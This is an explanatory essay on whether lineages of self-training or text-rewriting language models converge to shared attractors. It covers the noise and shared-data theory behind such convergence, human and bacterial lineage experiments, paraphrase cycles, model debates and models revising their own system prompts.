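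A calculation shows why uneven pushes close gaps. Suppose each shared shock either widens a gap by half or cuts it in half, with equal probability. One widening and one narrowing together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the gap, and five of each leave 24%. The average factor is still 1, so the average gap over many experiments stays the same, because the gap grows very large in a few of them. An experimenter who wants to detect this kind of convergence should look at the typical gap as well as the average.

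Nakao, Arai and Kawamura (2007), in *Noise-induced synchronization and clustering in ensembles of uncoupled limit-cycle oscillators*, worked out what happens when oscillators receive both common and private noise. In the long run, the probability of a phase difference θ is proportional to

1 / (D × [g(0) − g(θ)] + ε × h)

where D and ε are the strengths of the common and private noise, g(θ) describes how similarly the common noise acts on two oscillators that are θ apart, and h is the average effect of private noise. If there is only private noise, every phase difference is equally likely. If there is only common noise, the differences pile up at zero. With both, most pairs stay close but some do not. The group as a whole remains equally likely to be anywhere in the cycle, so the agreement reveals no preferred phase.

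For some kinds of common noise, g has several equal peaks. Nakao and colleagues simulated 200 oscillators under such noise and found two or three clusters where the formula predicted them. In an experiment with lineages, clusters like these could be mistaken for separate basins.

Common noise does not always synchronise oscillators. Teramae and Tanaka found that it makes small phase differences grow in a simple model of a neuron whose sensitivity jumps when it fires. They also found that private noise at 1% of the strength of the common noise is enough to make synchronised oscillators occasionally lose synchrony.

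These theorems do not directly apply to self-training loops, which are neither oscillators nor continuous equations. But sampling noise from a shared seed, of the kind Liu and Han studied, does act unevenly. The same random draw can change the next word of a model that is undecided between two words and have no effect on a model that strongly favours one. Shared sampling noise could therefore close gaps between lineages, though only experiments can show by how much.

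### The same outside text

A fixed share of outside text gives lineages a point of attraction of its own. Let a fraction q of every training set be the same text with an average score of h, and let the rest be the lineage's own output. If the learner on its own has a carry-over of a₀ and a point of attraction m₀, the next score is

a₀ × [(1 − q) × score + q × h] + (1 − a₀) × m₀

This is the minimal model with a = a₀ × (1 − q). The new m is an average of h and m₀, weighted in the ratio a₀ × q to 1 − a₀.

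Suppose that a₀ = 0.95 and m₀ = 20, and that a tenth of each training set is text with a score of 60. The carry-over falls to 0.855, so after ten generations a gap of 40 points shrinks to about 8 points, compared with 24 without the added text. The lineages gather around 46, about two-thirds of the way from m₀ to the text's score. If the text scored 30, they would gather around 27. When the learner's own pull is weak, a small amount of added text can therefore have more influence than the learner on where the lineages gather.

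The lineages must receive the same text to converge. If lineage A always gets text that scores 60 and lineage B always gets text that scores 30, the gap between them settles at about 20 points.

The theorem by Bertrand and colleagues guarantees stability only if real data make up more than two-thirds of the training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extends it to smaller shares. In the original theorem's notation, the extension allows up to c/(2Lε) synthetic items per real one, if Lε is smaller than c. If the model family can match the real data perfectly, any positive share of real data is enough for stability, and with nine synthetic items per real one the carry-over is 0.9. Both results cover only models that start near the best fit.

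### A pool that every lineage writes into

Lineages can also share text that they write themselves. Suppose that each lineage takes a fraction w of its training text from a common pool, to which all lineages contribute equally, and the rest from its own output:

next score = a × [(1 − w) × own score + w × pool average] + (1 − a) × m

The pool average is the same for every lineage, so it drops out of the gap, which is now multiplied by a × (1 − w) each generation. The average score of all lineages still has a carry-over of a. If a = 1 and w = 0.2, a gap of 40 points falls to about 4 in ten generations, even though the learner has no pull of its own. Lineages that start at 80 and 40 meet near 60. If a third lineage that starts at 0 joins the pool, all three meet near 40. The meeting point depends on which lineages contribute, and nothing keeps the group there afterwards.

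Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, analysed a fuller version for linear regression. A fraction α of each model's training data comes from the pool. The rest is real data, of which a fraction β belongs to that model alone and the remainder is common to all. If each data source carries the same amount of information, their rule reduces to

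next score = α × pool average + (1 − α) × [β × private data + (1 − β) × common data]

Each model here trains on the whole pool, and only its private data is its own, so the old gap disappears in one generation. A new gap replaces it, equal to (1 − α) × β times the difference between the private data. If α and β are both one-half and the private data are 40 points apart, the models stay 10 points apart.

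Each model's private data also reach the others through the pool, so a model can learn about topics its own data do not cover. In experiments with three small language models, the models came to perform similarly on each other's tasks once half of the training data came from the pool. If α is 1, the models train on no real data after the start, and their variance grows in proportion to the number of generations.

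These equations predict that a model that writes most of the pool will pull the others towards its own writing. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* tested this with eight models that restarted from their base weights in each of five generations. The share of the pool written by one of them, Phi-2, ranged from an equal share to 90%. Raising it above an equal share never brought the other models closer to Phi-2's text. At 90%, Phi-2 mainly slowed the others, leaving them about two and a half generations behind on a route that all eight followed.

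The direction in which the models changed came from another shared input, the penalties for repeating words that all of them used when generating text. These penalties made common words such as "the" and "of" rarer in every generation. When the researchers removed the penalties, these words became more common instead. A shared pool can therefore make lineages change together while the sampling settings determine the direction. The researchers suspect that models would move towards a dominant supplier if each continued from its previous weights, because the supplier's influence could then build up.

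### Selection by a common evaluator

An evaluator that chooses the training data can create an attractor of its own. Ferbach and colleagues model this with a reward r(x) for each output x. The current model writes K candidates, and the evaluator picks one of them with a probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs. If p(x) is the current probability of writing x, the next probability is

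p(x) × average of [K × e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the other K − 1 candidates)]

With very many candidates, this becomes

next p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under the current model)

Outputs with an above-average e^r become more common and the others become rarer. In every generation, the average of e^r rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until the average reaches the highest value available at the start and the variance vanishes. In the version with very many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same result as one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards a reward while penalizing it for moving away from a starting model. Here the weight of that penalty is 1/t.

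Suppose that an evaluator gives blunt answers twice the weight of flattering ones. In each generation, the odds of a flattering answer (the ratio of flattering to blunt answers) fall by half:

| Generation | Flattering answers in A | Flattering answers in B | Gap in points | Odds in A divided by odds in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 40 | 6 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 25% | 41.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 50% | 14.3% | 35.7 | 6 |
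| 5 | 11.1% | 2.0% | 9.1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 6 |

The gap in percentage points briefly widens and then closes, while the odds in lineage A remain six times those in lineage B throughout. On the log-odds scale, selection acts as a shared shock that moves both lineages in parallel. Their percentages converge only because a percentage cannot fall below zero. Both lineages do end up blunt, so this is a true attractor, but the evaluator's preference determines where it is. An evaluator that preferred flattery would send the same lineages to the other end of the scale.

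Selection can only choose among answers that a lineage already writes. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a lineage converges to the highest reward that its starting model could reach. If a lineage never writes a blunt answer, the evaluator can't choose one, so that lineage would stay flattering in this model while the others became blunt.

Selection also doesn't erase differences that the score ignores. The same theorem shows that the final distribution is the starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. Suppose the evaluator rewards only bluntness, and 90% of the blunt answers in lineage A are pessimistic but only 10% of those in lineage B are. Both lineages become entirely blunt, but A's answers remain 90% pessimistic and B's 10%, however long selection continues.

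In practice, few traits are completely unrelated to a score. Ferbach and colleagues selected small images from ten classes by how confident an image classifier was, regardless of the class it assigned. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and after repeated rounds the classes were no longer equally common. Similarly, a text judge designed to reward only clarity could, for example, make a model more flattering if flattering answers happened to be easier to read.

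Selection combined with a fixed reference text can completely remove the influence of a lineage's starting point. Suppose half of each training set comes from a text in which 50% of the answers are flattering, and the other half comes from the selection process in the table. Lineages that start with 80% and 40% flattering answers move to 58% and 38% after one generation, and to 40% and 36% after three. Both approach 36%, which neither the text nor the evaluator would produce alone. The carry-over near this point is about 0.37, so the lineages converge quickly at the end.

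Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a mixture stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution if it has fewer than 1/(K − 1) selected items per reference item. Their proof assumes that the lineage starts at the reference distribution, so it does not cover lineages that start far apart. Reference data also do not always outweigh an evaluator's influence. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes image models in which a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect of an adversary's selections.

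All these results assume an evaluator with fixed preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies users whose preferences change with the model they use, and this changes the possible end points. If each lineage had an evaluator that adapted to its output, selection might keep the lineages apart or separate them further.

### Evaluators that only measure

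An evaluator that only scores the finished texts cannot influence the lineages, but it can make them look more alike than they are. Suppose two lineages stay 40 points apart, but their writing becomes so garbled that a judge detects less and less of the difference. If the judge detects all of it at the start and a fifth of it after ten generations, the measured gap falls from 40 points to 8. The experimenter would estimate a carry-over of about 0.85 when the true value is 1.

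The experiment with Phi-2 used two encoders, which are models that turn each text into a list of numbers so that the distance between texts can be calculated. When all eight models contributed equally to the pool, the spread between them over five generations fell from 101 to 21 units with one encoder but stayed flat with the other, on the same texts. Both encoders showed the models moving in the same direction, so the evidence for parallel movement is stronger than the evidence for convergence.

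Using the same evaluator for selection and measurement makes the problem worse. When the lineages share a highest available reward, the theory of selection predicts that their scores from that evaluator will converge, whatever happens to traits it does not score. Convergence in those scores confirms that selection worked, but does not show that the lineages have become alike in other ways.

### What each shared input predicts

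The table lists each shared input with the change that would reveal its effect. If the attractor is a property of the learner, the lineages should still reach it under all of these changes, although they may take longer.

| Suspected cause of agreement | Change | Prediction if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise that pushes all scores equally | Repeat the experiment with new shared shocks | The lineages form an equally tight cluster around a different score |
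| Shared noise that acts unevenly | Give each lineage its own shocks | The lineages spread over several states, or over the whole range |
| The same outside text | Replace it with text that has a different average score | The meeting point moves in the direction of the new text's score |
| A common pool | Train each lineage only on its own output | The gap stops closing |
| An evaluator that selects | Reverse its preference, and also measure a trait unrelated to its score | The lineages move to the opposite end of the scale, and the gap on the unrelated trait stays open |
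| An evaluator that only measures | Score the saved texts again with a different evaluator | The gap reappears without any retraining |

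## Experiments with people and bacteria

Psychologists and evolutionary biologists have both run experiments with several lineages from each of several starting points.

### Chains of people learning a curve

Griffiths and Kalish proved that chains of idealised learners come to reflect the learners' prior, and they also helped test this prediction on people. In a 2007 experiment, 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette learned how the height of a vertical bar depended on the width of a horizontal one. In 50 training trials, each student saw a width, set a height with a slider, and then saw the correct height. Each student then completed 50 more trials without feedback, and those answers became the training data for the next student in the chain. The students did not know that anyone would learn from their answers.

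The first student in each chain learned one of four relations: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve, or a random pairing of widths and heights. Eight chains started from each relation, and every chain was nine students long. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. The exceptions all involved falling lines:

| Starting relation | Chains | Chains that produced a falling line at least once | Chains that settled on a falling line |
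|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Falling line | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| U-shaped curve | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Random pairing | 8 | 2 | 1 |

One more chain, which also produced a falling line along the way, had not settled on anything by the ninth student.

The falling line may be a rare state in a single stationary distribution, in which case chains from every start should eventually be in it equally often. Or the two chains that started on a falling line and ended there may have needed more time. We can't tell which from the counts, because even if the start no longer mattered, at least two of the three exceptions would come from the falling-line group about 15% of the time. The experimenters thought they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stationary distribution.

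Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, passed spoken sentences down chains of people over the web. These chains were also too short to converge, but they argue that such chains are still useful because the sentences move towards what listeners expect to hear.

The bar experiment has an advantage over most tests of convergence because the experimenters could predict the end point before running any chains. Earlier studies had shown that people tend to guess a rising line at first and need the least training to learn one, so the experimenters didn't have to see where the chains gathered and then call that place the prior.

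### Why one generation is not enough

Biases of the same size in one generation can lead to quite different end points, so measuring a learner's bias from its first answers, though much less work than running a chain, may not show where the chain would end. Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, had 512 people watch someone draw marbles of two colours from a container, or give an object two made-up names. Each person saw ten draws or namings in a ratio between 5:5 and 10:0, then produced ten of their own. Some people followed one container or object, and others six.

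Ferdinand and colleagues measured variation in bits of entropy. A 5:5 ratio has 1 bit and a 10:0 ratio has none, and the ratios that people saw had an average of 0.67 bits. People often made the ratios more regular:

| Task | Bits left after one learner | Bits left in the long run (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Marbles, six containers | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Names, one object | 0.48 | 0.16 |
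| Names, six objects | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Marbles from six containers lost 0.17 bits of variation in one generation, and names for one object lost nearly the same amount, 0.19 bits. In the long run, however, names for one object keep less than half as much variation as the marbles. Names for six objects lost the most in one generation but end up with more variation than names for one object.

Ferdinand and colleagues calculated the long-run figures without running chains of learners. They tabulated how often each ratio led to every other ratio, then derived the stationary distribution, which depends heavily on how often learners leave the extreme ratios. None of the 32 people who saw one object receive the same name ten times ever used the other name. If learners never did so, a single name would become permanent and the long-run variation would be zero. The researchers avoided this by adding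 a small number to every cell of the table, so the figure of 0.16 depends partly on the size of that number. With only 32 people, the true rate at which learners leave an extreme ratio could be anything up to about 9%.

Experiments on language models would face the same difficulty, because a rare change of disposition may hardly appear in one round of training but still determine which dispositions a lineage has most of the time.

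The experiment with names also shows that lineages can converge on one property and not on another. Among the 85 people who made the naming of one object more regular, 18 favoured the name they had seen less often. Ferdinand and colleagues treated the two names as interchangeable, so in their long-run distribution either name is equally likely to dominate. Two long chains would usually each use one name almost exclusively, but about half the time that name would differ between them. People's average use of the more common name hardly changed even though the variation fell, so an experimenter who tracked only that average would have missed the convergence.

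### Bacteria that moved from glucose to maltose

Evolutionary biologists want to know whether natural selection brings populations with different pasts to the same result. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes two main ways to test this. In a parallel replay experiment, identical populations evolve under identical conditions, much like training one starting model with several random seeds. In a historical difference experiment, populations first diverge and then evolve under the same conditions. Of the 51 laboratory studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, 35 used the first design and 14 used the second.

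*Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (Travisano, Mongold and colleagues, 1995) was the first study to use the second design to measure the effect of history explicitly. It began with 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one cell, that had lived separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. A generation here is one doubling of the population, and the bacteria went through six or seven a day. Travisano and colleagues used one clone from each population to start three new populations. All 36 then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

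At first, the founders differed greatly in their fitness on maltose. Biologists measure fitness by growing two strains together and comparing their growth rates. After 1,000 generations, most of these differences had disappeared. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, still depended much more on which founder a population came from.

### How replicates separate chance from history

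Travisano and colleagues divided the outcome into three parts. Adaptation is the average change across all populations. Chance is the variation among populations that share a founder, since those populations started out identical and lived under the same conditions. History is the variation among populations with different founders, beyond what chance would produce.

The same division works for self-training. Suppose that an experimenter starts three lineages from each of three dispositions and scores their sycophancy from 0 to 100:

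| Starting score | Final scores | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44, 50, 56 | 50 |
| 40 | 38, 44, 50 | 44 |
| 0 | 32, 38, 44 | 38 |

The average score rises from 40 to 44, so adaptation is 4 points. The variance among lineages with the same start is 36, which is the estimate for chance. The three averages also have a variance of 36, but chance contributes to this too, because each average comes from only three lineages. With r replicates per founder,

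history = variance of the founders' averages − chance / r

which gives 36 − 36/3 = 24, or a standard deviation of about 5 points. The starting scores had a standard deviation of 40 points, so about an eighth of the original spread is left. In the minimal model, this fraction is a^t. Nine lineages give only a rough estimate, but they give one.

Suppose the experimenter had run only the first lineage from each start. The final scores would be 44, 38 and 32, exactly as far apart as the scores of three lineages that share a start, so the experimenter could not tell whether the starting dispositions still mattered. Adding more founders with one lineage each would not help, because every difference between founders would still mix the effects of history and chance. Each founder therefore needs several lineages, and each lineage needs to be scored more than once so that measurement error is not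 mistaken for chance differences between lineages.

However, this division counts a shock that moves all the lineages together as adaptation, whether it comes from an attractor or from correlated drift. Replicates that share their random draws also vary less than independent ones would, which makes the effect of chance look too small, so even a small accidental difference between founders can look like an effect of history.

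### Fitness converges more easily than other traits

Fitness is a special trait because it is what natural selection acts on. It has followed very similar paths in the replicate populations of the long-term glucose experiment that supplied the founders (The LTEE, the experiment's website). The biologists who run the experiment do not find this too surprising, because fitness combines the effects of many underlying changes. Populations can reach the same growth rate through different mutations.

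Blount and colleagues report that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often differ in fitness elsewhere. A test of self-training lineages should therefore also use prompts unlike those in the training loop, since models that give similar answers to the training prompts may give different answers to others.

Traits can also converge at different speeds. *Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense* (2026) describes laboratory populations of fruit flies in which ancestry quickly stopped influencing most traits but took longer to stop influencing egg-laying early in life. In an earlier experiment on the same system, populations that switched from a 70-day life cycle to a 9-day one had not fully converged with established 9-day populations after about 160 generations.

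Agreement may also end after a very long time. The 12 glucose populations had evolved in broadly similar ways for more than 31,000 generations when one began to feed on citrate, another substance in the medium. None of the others had done so by generation 65,000. Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from frozen samples of the citrate-feeding population, taken at many points in its past. Citrate feeding evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had probably made it possible. An experimenter who saves the model from every generation can use the same method to find out when a lineage became likely to diverge from the others.

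### Founders that are more distantly related

The founders on maltose had been apart for only 2,000 generations, and more distant relatives may not converge so readily. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, started with four natural strains of *E. coli*. They made three versions of each strain, each with one added mutation, which gave 16 founders including the originals. Each founder started three populations in each of four environments, and all 192 populations evolved for 2,000 generations.

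Differences between the natural strains still had a significant effect on fitness at the end, and in two of the four environments they mattered more than adaptation did. This was partly because the initial fitness gaps between strains were larger than the changes over 2,000 generations. But even when Smith and colleagues analysed only the change in fitness, the strain mattered in three environments. The effect of chance was usually too small to detect, so only populations from the same founder ended up much alike.

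Gaps between populations close only if those that start behind improve more than those ahead. Smith and colleagues found this pattern among versions of the same strain, where the fitter versions gained less in 15 of 16 comparisons. They did not find it consistently across the four natural strains.

Even closely related populations do not always converge. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) reports an experiment with ten founders from one ancestor that had adapted to 42.2 °C in two different ways. After 1,000 generations at 19 °C, differences between founders still explained 23% of the variation in fitness, and how they had adapted to heat explained another 10%. Blount and colleagues conclude that convergence becomes less likely the longer populations have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

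Language models that are fine-tuned from one base model to have different dispositions are more like the close relatives than the natural strains. Their convergence would be weak evidence that lineages from different base models also converge.

### Where the cause of convergence lies

The populations on maltose shared both an environment and a recent ancestor, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. The environment favoured the same improvements in all of them, and the genome they inherited may have made the same improvements accessible.

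Changing the environment is one way to start separating its effect from that of ancestry. *Beyond fixation* (2026) describes populations that had evolved under one of two selection regimes, A or C, before moving to the other. The former A populations came to resemble established C populations genetically, and the former C populations came to resemble established A populations. Newcomers and established populations still differed at only a few places in the genome. The regime therefore determined which end point a population reached. Shared ancestry probably contributed to the convergence too, since selection seems to have acted in every replicate on the same genetic variants, which the populations already carried at the start.

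The students in the bar experiment also had much in common. They attended the same university, and most had probably seen many graphs in which one quantity rises with another. The experimenters point out that a prior may come from experience with other data and need not be innate. The students also used the same screen and slider, which may have made it natural to answer a wider bar with a taller one. The chains show that these learners were drawn towards a rising line in this task. To find out whether the preference comes from schooling, the apparatus or human learning in general, an experimenter would have to repeat the chains with people of a different background and with a different way of answering.

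## Experiments with models whose weights stay fixed

Experimenters can replace one language model with another more easily than they can change the schooling of a chain of people. The experiments of this kind that need the least compute involve no training. A model takes a text as input and produces a new one, which becomes the next input. A lineage is therefore a chain of texts, and a generation is one round of this process.

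The model's weights stay fixed in these loops, so the same tendencies shape the text in every generation. The loops can show how a text changes as a particular model processes it repeatedly, but they give no direct evidence about self-training, in which the weights change and the tendencies may change with them. A researcher who finds an attractor this way still has to retrain models to learn whether it persists under self-training.

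Zhu and Griffiths used such a loop to estimate a model's prior, which required them to assume that the model was a Bayesian learner. Perez and colleagues avoided that assumption by defining an attractor only from the texts' scores, regardless of what draws the texts toward it.

### Estimating an attractor from the first and last texts

Perez and colleagues started with 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. They scored every text in the experiment automatically for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and chose the starting texts to cover a wide range of scores. Every model in a chain received the same instruction, either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Six models, all since superseded, ran each task from each text with five random seeds, for a total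 of 1,800 chains of 50 generations.

In one of the comments, the writer angrily tells someone that they are no friend. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, it was still a message ending a friendship, but a more polite one. After 50 rounds of taking inspiration from the text, it had become an essay on authentic relationships, and after 50 continuations, it was a tribute to a dead friend.

For each combination of model, task and property, the researchers fitted their line to 100 chains:

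final score = I + s × initial score

The strength is again 1 − s, and the attractor lies where the line predicts no change, at I / (1 − s). Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1 and its line has I = 0.2 and s = 0.6. The attractor is then at 0.5, with a strength of 0.4. A text that starts at −0.6 should reach −0.16 after 50 generations and 0.10 after 100, while a text that starts at 0.5 should stay there. If s were 0, the initial score would have no effect on the final one, and the strength would be 1.

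All 72 combinations had a slope that implies an attractor. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise in the initial scores also flattens the line. The differences in strength are more informative:

| Stronger attractor | Weaker attractor | Difference in strength (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
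| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |

Toxicity has the strongest attractors, but they lie at the bottom of the toxicity scale. Only the five comments were chosen to vary in toxicity, so the slope for toxicity probably depends on a few texts.

Perez and colleagues told Llama3-8B to make anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes to each text. The attractors became stronger as the instructions allowed more change, except for the attractor in text length. A model told to preserve a text's meaning also preserves much of what distinguishes one lineage from another. How much of the difference between lineages persists therefore depends partly on the task, and the same model can have a strong attractor under one instruction and a weak one under another.

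The position of the attractor varied too. For positivity, it was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower for Llama3-8B than for GPT-4o-mini, and the results were more positive when models took inspiration from a text or continued it than when they rephrased it. The instruction-tuned versions of two models had attractors at shorter and more difficult texts than their base versions. When two different models took turns in a chain, the attractor often, but not always, lay between the two models' own attractors. So the attractor is not the same for all language models.

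A single fitted line cannot represent two attractors. In the chains of both Llama models, the positivity scores gathered around two separate values. If initial scores were spread evenly from −1 to 1, and every text below 0 ended at −0.5 and every text above 0 ended at 0.5, the fitted line would have a slope of 0.75. The formula would then give a weak attractor at 0, where no text ends up. A plot of final against initial scores would show the two groups.

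The formula also assumes that the next 50 generations will act like the first 50. But the first model in each chain rewrites a human text, and every later one rewrites a model's text. If most of the change happens in the first step, the slope will overstate the pull that remains. Perez and colleagues checked the assumption by estimating attractors from the first ten generations and comparing them with the texts after 50. They judged the match by eye and found it good.

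They also found that the first step can mislead in the other direction. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first produced less toxic writing than Llama3-8B, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic. As in the experiments on marbles and made-up names, one generation was not enough to predict the end point.

### Attractors that repeat every two generations

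An attractor can be a cycle rather than a single point. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row, and the texts tended to alternate between two versions. For example, in one paraphrase, the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, was a "safeguard" that stops a majority from "dominating" the minority. In the next it was a "protection" against "overpowering" the minority, and then the first wording returned.

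The researchers used edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones, to measure how closely each text matched the one two generations earlier. They subtracted the average distance from 1, which gave scores of 0.60 for Llama3-70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score has to be compared with the distance between neighbouring generations. With a prompt that demanded varied grammar, texts two generations apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a text and its direct paraphrase differed by 0.68. The texts were therefore returning to earlier versions while still changing at every step.

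The task largely determines the length of the cycle. A paraphrase must differ from its input and keep the meaning, and the version before the input already does both. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier version and asked for a text that differed from both, the cycle lengthened to three generations.

The two-generation cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts, alternated among four models or made the sampling more random. They conclude that the models favour similar wordings. That is plausible, although models trained on much the same text could share such preferences even if they had nothing in common in how they learn. Small edits had little effect. Replacing 5% of each text with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

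Two lineages that share a cyclic attractor can look different when an experimenter compares them at a single generation. Suppose both alternate between scores of 30 and 50, but one is at 30 whenever the other is at 50. They differ by 20 points in every generation, however long the experiment runs, yet both average 40 over any two successive generations. An experimenter should therefore score several consecutive generations and compare the averages as well as the individual scores.

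The paraphrases also kept most of the original sentence's meaning, so sentences with different meanings ended in different cycles. The lineages shared a tendency to alternate, but no text or opinion attracted all of them.

### Conversations between two models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, let two models debate for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial topics, one in favour and one against. In self-play, both sides were copies of the same model. An encoder turned every response into a list of 384 numbers. The researchers then subtracted each topic's average so that the numbers would reflect how a model argued more than what it argued about.

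The seven main models started close together and moved apart, each towards its own region. The same pattern appeared when both sides were neutral discussants and when the researchers repeated some of the debates with three seeds. The end points therefore seem to be specific to the model, in that a model departs from the topic average in a similar way on different topics. This does not show that the topic matters less than the model, because subtracting the topic average had already removed most differences between topics.

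How distinct these regions are is less certain. Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the model's own end points. They treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of separation, and it was above 1 for the seven models and for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran for only ten turns. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals

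spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centres)²

where spread is the average squared distance of a group's points from their own centre. The ratio is therefore above 1 for practically any two groups, and two groups that coincide exactly would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. For these four, the centre of the nearest other group is closer than the model's own end points typically are. The groups may still be distinct in 384 dimensions, but this score cannot show it.

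The models' behaviour is clearer evidence. A separate model scored the debates for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. In neutral discussions, the models also settled at different levels of support for the statements debated. Grok 4.1 remained more supportive, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint.

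When different models debated each other, their final responses were 24% closer together on average than their responses in self-play. The pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Some models were also influenced more than others. On average, Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way along the line from its own self-play end point to its partner's, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%.

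Mixed pairs therefore usually ended up between the two self-play end points when measured along the line joining them, but they also moved sideways from that line by about 80% of its length. The percentages along the line probably overstate the partner's influence. If a model's self-play response happened to be unusual, a fresh response would tend to be closer to that model's norm, and the calculation counts part of this shift as movement towards the partner. The 24% figure avoids this problem because it compares only the distances between final responses.

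In these debates, the opposing roles are the closest equivalent to different starting dispositions. In mixed pairs, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whether they started in favour or against. Grok's responses in the two roles became more similar by the encoder's measure, but its stated positions remained different. A finding of convergence between lineages can therefore depend on whether the experimenter measures style or opinion.

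### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, comes closest to testing whether a model's stated values have an attractor. The model repeatedly revises its own system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before every conversation, starting from an empty one. In each generation, it reads the current prompt, drafts a new one and tries it out in conversations with a copy of itself. It can then adopt the draft, abandon it, or declare that no further change is needed. If it adopts the draft, the next generation starts from that prompt and a note explaining the change.

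Each of six models ran three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. The first instruction gave the model no goal, the second was to make itself happier, and the third was to create a better version of itself. Runs were limited to 20 generations, except for one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to 101.

| Model | Runs in which the model declared itself finished | Average number of generations (range) | Drafts not adopted |
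|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 (1–10) | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 (1–7) | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 (6–20) | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 (3–20) | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 (4–20) | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 (2–20) | 4% |

The averages count the long GPT-4o run as 20 generations. Stroganov counts a run as converged when the model declares itself finished, which is different from convergence between lineages. Whether a run finished depended mostly on the model, but for some models it also depended on the instruction. GPT-5.1 finished all three runs that had no goal and none of the runs that aimed at happiness. Grok-4 finished all six runs under those two instructions but none of the runs that asked it to improve itself, which a technical limit ended after 18 or 19 generations.

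A model may end a run before its prompt has stabilized, or keep editing the prompt long after its behaviour has stabilized. The Claude models ended six of their 18 runs after a single generation, which is too early to show any pull toward an attractor. When asked to improve itself, GPT-4o kept its prompt about the same length but replaced about 30% of the distinct words in each generation.

To test whether such edits changed the model's answers, Stroganov generated answers with an old prompt and its replacement, then had the same model judge which answer was better. The model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped. For GPT-4o, swapping the order changed the verdict in all 20 comparisons. Rewriting the prompt may have had no effect on GPT-4o's answers, but the comparisons cannot show that the answers were equally good, because a judge that always prefers the first answer would give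 the same result.

Gemini 3 Pro may have entered a cycle. In one run aimed at happiness, it adopted a series of personas, each criticising the last. A "Gardener" appeared in generations 5, 11, 15 and 20, and a "Weaver" in generations 10, 14 and 19. The intervals are irregular and come from a single run, so the model may just have been reusing a few images it produces often.

### An attractor, or values that were already there?

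To test for attractors, Stroganov checked each final prompt for words from 14 families, such as honesty, curiosity, safety and playfulness. Stroganov measured the similarity of two prompts by their Jaccard overlap, the number of families found in both divided by the number found in at least one. Final prompts by the same model had an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for prompts by different models. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels 5,000 times, prompts with the same label had an average overlap of 0.49, and chance alone would produce an average as high as 0.59 less than one time in a thousand.

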